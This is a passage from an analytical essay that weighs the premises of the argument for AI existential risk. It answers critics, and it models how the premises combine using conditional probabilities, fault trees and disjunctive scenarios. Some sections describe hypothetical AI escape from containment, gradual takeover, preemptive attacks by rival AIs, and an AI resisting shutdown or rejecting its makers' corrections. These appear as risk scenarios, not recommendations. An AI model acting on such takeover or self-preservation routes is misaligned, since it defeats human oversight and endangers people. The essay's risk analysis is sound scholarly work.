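They give no counts for any of these findings, so "many" could mean thirty papers or seventy. On consciousness, they cite nine papers as examples, or 11% of the sample, but the true share may be much higher. They published the list of papers, so someone else could count.

Their charge of anthropomorphism also covers two different practices. One is measuring a machine's performance against a person's. METR's time horizons, for example, use the working time of skilled people as a unit, which doesn't assume that models resemble people internally. The other is expecting a machine to fear death because people do. This is a poor inference, but the risk argument doesn't rely on it. Instrumental convergence, whatever its other problems, gives an AI a reason to protect itself that doesn't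 depend on feelings.

The complaint that papers on AI risk ignore material conditions is more damaging. The power premise and the self-improvement premise both depend on how fast people can build chips and power stations, and on who controls them. A paper that describes AI as an agent whose abilities simply keep growing leaves out much of what would determine whether those premises are true. Bareis and colleagues credit Thorstad as one of the few who do consider material conditions.

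The verdict of Bareis and colleagues may not apply beyond the journal articles they reviewed. They chose indexed journals because they expected high standards of argument there, but they also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their sample therefore leaves out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MIRI's essays, Grace's outline and the LessWrong threads, where proponents state the premises most fully and answer objections. It also leaves out many critics, who seem to publish elsewhere, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge. They ran their search before the persuasion experiments, the measurements of AI research and the mathematical proofs of 2026.

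The review is decent evidence that journal papers on AI catastrophe up to 2024 often supported their claims poorly. It is much weaker evidence about the best versions of the argument. Even for the 81 papers, the phrase "wishful worries" is too strong, because a danger can be plausible even if a paper fails to establish it.

### Whether anybody had examined the premises

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, is harsher about AGI. In the subtitle of his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls it an illusion that "distorts and distracts" digital governance. His own institute, the Internet Governance Project, announced an earlier version in *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), which lists three fallacies behind the fear of extinction. One is the idea that a machine could have general intelligence like a human's. Another is anthropomorphism,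 which here means expecting machines to have human-like goals, desires and a drive to preserve themselves. The third concerns how much power superior calculating intelligence would bring.

These objections concern the content of the premises, so we can judge them on their merits. The first fails if an AI needs only to be better than people at the tasks that would decide a struggle for control. The second works against stories about resentful machines, but not against an AI that resists shutdown to finish a task. The third reveals a real weakness, since the evidence supports only a modest version of the power premise. But that version may be enough if AI also has speed, numbers and access to resources.

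The announcement also wrongly calls Mueller's paper "the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions and logic" behind these fears. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improvement in 2008, Ngo questioned realism about rationality in 2018, Müller and Cannon criticized the orthogonality thesis in 2021, and Grace published a long list of weaknesses in the whole argument in 2022. Several of these people belong to, or work close to, the community accused of not examining its assumptions.

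Years of internal debate don't show that the premises are right, though. People who find them unconvincing are less likely to join the community or stay in it, so those still debating tend to agree on much already. Corrections can also be slow, as Thornley's was on coherence theorems. Popular versions of the arguments often leave out the disputes. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares treat their chimpanzee comparison as obvious, despite Henrich's rival explanation. The premises have been examined, then, but it is fair to say that many readers meet them without the objections.

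### Values inside the definition

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) treat intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling people healthy, for example, describes their bodies and implies that they are in a good state. Calling people intelligent likewise describes their abilities and praises them, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities deserve praise. Two of the three had already applied this idea to IQ tests and AI benchmarks in *Making Intelligence* (2022).

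They then classify definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices behind them. Their examples include OpenAI's 2018 charter, Bostrom's book, and *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers for measuring progress. Some of the choices are:

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which work counts? | Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Also things people value for other reasons (*Levels of AGI*) |
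| Do physical tasks count? | No (*Levels of AGI*) | Yes: enter an average American home and make coffee (Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test) |
| Must the system be general? | Yes (most people who use the term AGI) | No (Bostrom) |
| What is the unit of comparison? | A single person or system (most benchmarks) | Also groups, up to all of humanity (Bostrom) |
| Does judging goals count? | No, only achieving them (Legg and Hutter) | Yes (an alternative that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise) |

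They add that sceptics risk treating AGI as more uniform than it is. Mueller's first fallacy is an example, because Bostrom doesn't claim that superintelligence has to be general.

Hidden values matter where a step in the argument depends on an overall ranking of intelligence, since somebody has to choose how much each task counts, but they matter much less where the step depends only on specified abilities. In medicine, people disagree about whether deafness is an illness or a difference, and no medical test will settle it, but a doctor can still predict that an untreated burst appendix will probably kill the patient. Similarly, people can disagree about whether a system that breaks into power stations but can't make coffee is intelligent, but the answer doesn't change the danger to the power stations.

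The last row of the table affects the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence includes judging goals well, a superintelligence whose only goal is to count sand is a contradiction in terms. People could still build that system, but they would have to call it something else.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more interested in the design question of whether people want machines that serve any goal their makers choose or machines that can question those goals. Writers who define intelligence as skill at achieving goals can easily overlook that choice. The second kind of machine has its own danger, though, because an AI that can reject its makers' goals might also reject their corrections.

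The same three researchers and thirteen others turned this into advice for their field in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025). They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. According to reports they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter. Another is presenting a value-laden goal as purely technical, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence in this category. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to give more people a say in choosing them.

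They concede that they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, but they still think the word has too much cultural baggage to be useful. These objections concern what researchers should aim for, so the risk argument could still be sound. Yudkowsky and Soares also want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, though for a different reason.

### Intelligence and the ranking of people

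Other critics look at how people have used the idea of ranking minds. Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have long used the concept of intelligence to justify hierarchies, including the rule of men over women and of colonisers over the colonised. Intelligence testing became part of eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who has children. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had classed as feeble-minded. Cave also argues that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fears of superintelligence, because people who are used to the idea that the cleverest people rule will easily imagine a cleverer machine ruling them.

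The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a broader accusation in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind much of the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its language of safety helps it evade accountability. Criticism of this kind continues in *Disabling Intelligences* (Quinn 2026), which recommends a book that connects eugenics with mistaken ideas about AI.

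An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and that doesn't make correlation coefficients less accurate. The risk argument also differs from eugenics in substance. Eugenicists thought that supposedly superior people *should* have more children and more influence, whereas people who make the risk argument think that a more capable machine *could* take power and that this would be a disaster.

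A claim's history matters when it explains why the claim feels obvious and the claim has little other support. This makes Cave's criticism relevant to the power premise. If readers accept the gorilla comparison because they already associate intelligence with ruling, its intuitive appeal is poor evidence. Persuasion experiments and handicap chess games are better evidence because their results don't depend on what anyone finds intuitive.

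Gebru and Torres also group together people who want opposite things, since some rationalists want to stop the development of superintelligence and others are building it. Torres has similarly said that effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future to those of accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Even if that is true, the two groups disagree about whether the machines would kill everyone before that future arrived, and the risk argument is about that question.

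One of Gebru and Torres's arguments, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report it in the position paper, does not depend on historical claims. They argue that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, which is hard to do for a system that its makers advertise as able to act in any environment. This is a good objection to building such systems, and it supports the worry that people would fail to control them.

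### Who gains from the warnings

O'Sullivan argues that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. On this view, executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians by warning that AI might end it, and a company working on humanity's last invention can excuse itself from ordinary business standards. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly describes the promise that AGI will transform society as central to the industry's pitch to investors.

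O'Sullivan's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission gave way to profit. That reading is plausible, but it doesn't weaken the risk argument. If commercial pressure can override a board meant to restrain a company, there is more reason to worry about what the company builds.

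A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it has a motive to warn whether or not the danger is real. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and then hears an executive warn of it. If the executive would give this warning 50% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 56%. If the warning also attracts investors, and this raises the second figure to 40%, the estimate should rise only to 24%. If the executive would give the warning equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 20% rather than fall, because the warning is then no evidence of either danger or safety.

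Commercial motives also can't explain where the argument came from. Good published his version in 1965, and Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded. Those motives may well explain why the argument later spread so far. O'Sullivan concedes that the early abstract work clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later informed policy.

Critics can misjudge motives too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of the existential-risk agenda, and his 2023 manifesto listed existential risk among the ideas to fight. Yet Bareis and colleagues name him among those who helped bring that agenda to the centre of US policymaking.

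O'Sullivan's other charge is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic management and moderators who view violent material to train filters. This is a factual claim about politics, and the essay offers little evidence for it. One example is a US executive order that put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, months before the essay appeared. Rules about future models also don't show that governments would otherwise have protected warehouse workers.

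One can criticise these priorities without dismissing the risk. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both undermine good governance.

Critics have interests too. AlgorithmWatch works on accountability and wants it to get more attention. Academics who study present harms could gain funding if governments spent less on extinction. The position paper against AGI has two authors who worked at Google and two who worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. We can't conclude from these interests that the critics are wrong, and the same goes for people who work at AI safety organisations.

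Motive matters most when outsiders have to take someone's word for a claim. They don't have to trust Anthropic about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after several independent checks. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for its estimate that AI has sped up its own research, and the company gains if investors believe that its models are accelerating their own development. The charge of self-interest therefore has the most force against the current evidence for the self-improvement premise. Anthropic could answer much of the charge by letting more outsiders examine the data.

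## Putting the premises together

Someone can think that each of the six premises is probably true and still doubt that all of them are. How strong that doubt should be depends on whether the premises tend to be true or false together. It also matters whether the risk argument needs all six, since a different version of it might work without one of them.

### How the premises support one another

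In the usual version of the argument, the premises form a chain. If intelligence lies on a single scale, "above human" has a meaning. If there is headroom above the human level, self-improvement can continue past it, turning a small lead into a large one. The power premise explains why that lead matters, and the orthogonality thesis and the coherence premise explain why it is dangerous.

Some of these links are logical, because one premise can't be true, or can't support the conclusion, without the other. Others are evidential, so learning that one premise is true should make us more confident in the next. And some premises seem to belong together only because people imagine a superintelligence with both of the properties they describe.

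| Link | Kind | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Single scale → headroom | Logical, but replaceable | A meaning for "far above human", though being better at every relevant task would do instead |
| Headroom → self-improvement | Logical, plus some evidence | Room to improve; also, AI that finds new proofs may find new training methods |
| Self-improvement → power | Logical | A large advantage for the power premise to apply to |
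| Coherence → orthogonality | Logical | A lasting goal, without which an AI can't have a lasting bad one |
| Single scale → coherence | Shared picture | Nothing: a system could top every ranking without having goals of its own |

The power premise applies only if an AI has a large advantage in intelligence. Self-improvement could produce that advantage, but it is not evidence that the advantage would bring power, so the link from self-improvement to power is easy to overrate.

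The coherence premise also weakens the argument in one way, by making an AI somewhat less likely to improve itself on its own initiative. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason not to build a more capable successor unless it can make sure the successor shares that goal, which is the problem human developers have now. A company could still order the AI to do the research.

### One definition behind several premises

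The premises of an argument can be persuasive largely because they share a view of intelligence. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists about intelligence expect AI to surpass humans on a single scale, develop coherent goals, and seek things useful for almost any goal. All three expectations come from the realists' view of what intelligence is.

The theoretical agent AIXI shows how the goal-achievement definition can have this effect. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent one score, so there is a single scale. AIXI has the highest possible score, so there is headroom above humans. It accepts any reward signal, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it is perfectly coherent. It will tend to take control of others when that would bring more reward. Only the self-improvement premise is missing, because AIXI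 is already optimal. Anyone who pictures a superintelligence as something like AIXI will find the other five premises obvious and may count them as separate reasons for concern, although they all come from one mathematical object that no computer can run.

Switching between meanings of "intelligence" can also hide a real doubt. Suppose someone is 95% confident that AI will far surpass people at research and planning, but gives such an AI only a 60% chance of being able to win a struggle for control. The chance of an AI that could win is then 57%. If "intelligence" means skill at research and planning, the doubt is about the power premise. Under the goal-achievement definition, the power premise is nearly certain and the doubt is about the headroom premise. Someone who combines the 95% for headroom under the first meaning with the near-certainty about power under the second will end up at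 about 95%, a mistake the substitution test catches.

Luuk finds a similar confusion in arguments for fast takeoff, between making an AI more intelligent and giving it more knowledge. To distinguish the two, Luuk compares the intelligence of two systems only when they can read the same information. If an AI gets more information by hacking, Luuk counts that as an increase in its control over the world. If it gets more by running experiments, it has to wait for the results.

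Much of the evidence for the premises doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. People who disagree about the definition can still agree that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, since the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. But the best evidence for both headroom and self-improvement comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. If AI turned out to be much weaker at everything else, both premises would lose support.

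### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose, for illustration, that an argument has six independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Now suppose that the premises depend on a shared view of intelligence, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is wrong, each has a 65% chance. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, halfway between the two, but the chance that all six are true is

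$$0.5 \times 0.95^6 + 0.5 \times 0.65^6 \approx 0.41$$

| | Independent premises | Premises with a shared view |
|---|---|---|
| Any one premise is true | 80% | 80% |
| All six are true | 26% | 41% |
| Three or more are false | 10% | 18% |

In this example, the shared assumption makes the whole argument more likely to be right, because the premises tend to be true together. It also makes the argument more fragile. If a critic showed that the assumption was wrong, the probability of each premise would fall only from 80% to 65%, but the probability that all six are true would fall from 41% to 8%.

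This assumes that 80% is the right figure for each premise. If someone reached 80% by counting the same definition as new support for each premise, they should lower the individual figures before combining them. Even if each of the six premises does have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are related.

Risk analysts represent these relationships with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The example above is a small one, with arrows from the shared view to each premise. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that some simpler models treat factors as independent and so miss these connections. But a network needs many more probabilities than these models do, and experts find it hard to estimate them well.

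### Whether to multiply the steps

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), which Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 as an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It considers AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power would help it. The steps are events rather than premises about intelligence, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

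| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power in these ways and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
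| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. With low and high estimates for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Yudkowsky thinks this way of reasoning is a trap. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, blames three errors for estimates of this kind:

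- People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If Trump had won several primaries, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen people could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he knew of no other route to revival that was nearly as likely. He wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

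In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) argues that the third error affects Carlsmith's estimate. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares suggests also listing the steps to survival, which might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

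Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many things to go a certain way. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery, is as unlikely as multiplying the probabilities implies. If a hidden factor makes several steps more likely together, the best remedy is to make that factor its own step. Carlsmith also doubts that all three of Soares's conditions are necessary, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

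The number of steps explains only a small part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares put the chance of catastrophe at 77% using three steps and 69% using quick guesses for Carlsmith's six. Carlsmith got about 5% both ways, though partly by trying to keep the two versions consistent. On the three-step version, Carlsmith gave 35% to the claim that safe AI would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive AI, and Soares gave 95%. For the last step, that deployed AI would then disempower humanity, Carlsmith gave 20% and Soares 95%. Most of the gap therefore comes from different views about AI and how people would respond to it.

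The choice of steps can raise or lower the estimate, as a more recent exchange shows. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered with a deliberately bad argument. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it every year, so a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival each year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

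Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, but the choice of steps and numbers deserves checking. One way to check it is to estimate the chance of survival in steps too. If someone's chances of catastrophe and survival add up to far more or less than 100%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

### Several routes to one outcome

Engineers use fault trees to deal with Yudkowsky's second error, overlooking other routes. They put the failure they want to prevent at the top and the events that could cause it below. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. American regulators published the first large study of this kind, on nuclear reactors, in 1975.

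Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI that repeatedly improves itself. Near the top are six conditions that must all hold:

1. Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
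6. Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

This model requires many things to go wrong, but several of those lower down can go wrong in more than one way. Containment, for example, could fail because developers never tried it or because the AI escaped.

Barrett and Baum marked some gates "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which type to use. This uncertainty can matter as much as uncertainty about the probabilities. Suppose the safety measures taken before self-improvement and those taken during it each have an independent 30% chance of failing. If either set is enough to keep the AI safe, the chance that safety fails is 9%, because both sets would have to fail. If both sets are necessary, the chance is 51%.

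Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they considered many of them too uncertain. A fault tree also contains only the failures its makers thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is a more serious problem for general-purpose AI than for a reactor, because engineers can't list in advance all the ways such AI might fail.

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) describes routes to catastrophe that the standard story leaves out. Sotala worries that a single detailed scenario, in which a superintelligent AI escapes and takes over the world, is easy to dismiss and draws attention away from others. An AI might not have to escape, for instance, because its owners might release it to keep up with competitors. Or it might officially only give advice, but be right so often that nobody would risk their job by ignoring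 it.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that listing many routes to disaster can overstate the risk if the routes share a requirement. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to disaster. But if all ten require governments to ignore clear warnings, and there is only a 20% chance of that, the total can't exceed 20%.

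### The argument with a premise removed

Without the **self-improvement premise**, companies could still reach superintelligence by ordinary engineering. Harms agrees with Bentham's Bulldog that the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. But slower progress allows more time for a limited disaster that serves as a warning, so people's reaction to one would matter more. Carlsmith thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, research bans and intense international cooperation could follow. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change minds but doubts it will happen, because an AI would have to be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He expects people to waste any smaller warnings.

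Even if intelligence has no **single scale**, an AI could be dangerous because of a few abilities. Sotala calls these "crucial capabilities" and discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good an AI would have to be at any of them depends on the defences it faces, so judging this version of the argument requires comparing attack and defence in each field rather than measuring overall intelligence.

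Denying **headroom** rules out a mind far better than ours, but not a very large number of fast copies of a roughly human-level AI. An AI with enough authority might not need those copies, and the danger would then depend mainly on what people connect AI to. Sotala notes that a person authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. Luuk similarly describes a "disaster waiting to happen", in which equipment capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorisation barrier protects it.

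Suppose instead that the **power premise** is false, and intelligence alone brings little power. People could still give AI power. In Sotala's "gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because AI makes them well. People know this is risky, but by then they have built a great deal around the AI and don't want to give up the benefits.

Rejecting the **orthogonality thesis** weakens the standard argument more. If sufficiently intelligent AI always acquired good goals and acted on them, Barrett and Baum's fifth condition would fail and the catastrophe they describe could not happen. AI below that level of intelligence could still be dangerous. Sotala imagines several such AIs that each fear a rival will act first. An AI with a 5% chance of success now and a 2% chance later has a reason to attack now, even though it will probably fail. Such attacks could kill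 millions of people without ending humanity, so this version of the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the original.

If the **coherence premise** is false, there may be no AI that patiently pursues a bad goal, but accidents and misuse could still add up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes a *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where people no longer trust what they see, automation has caused mass unemployment, and surveillance has weakened democracy. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and governments too divided to cooperate drift into war.

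This version needs hardly any of the six premises, because ordinary AI systems under human direction could do all the damage. But it needs other claims that are just as hard to establish, especially that problems would build up faster than people could fix them and that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh's collapse differs from Sotala's gradual takeover, in which everything may keep running smoothly while people lose the ability to change course.

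The combined risk from these versions depends on how much they overlap. For three versions with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is 30% if no two can happen together, but only 10% if all three would happen in exactly the same circumstances. Most of them require people to notice a problem too late or fail to act on it, so they probably overlap a good deal.
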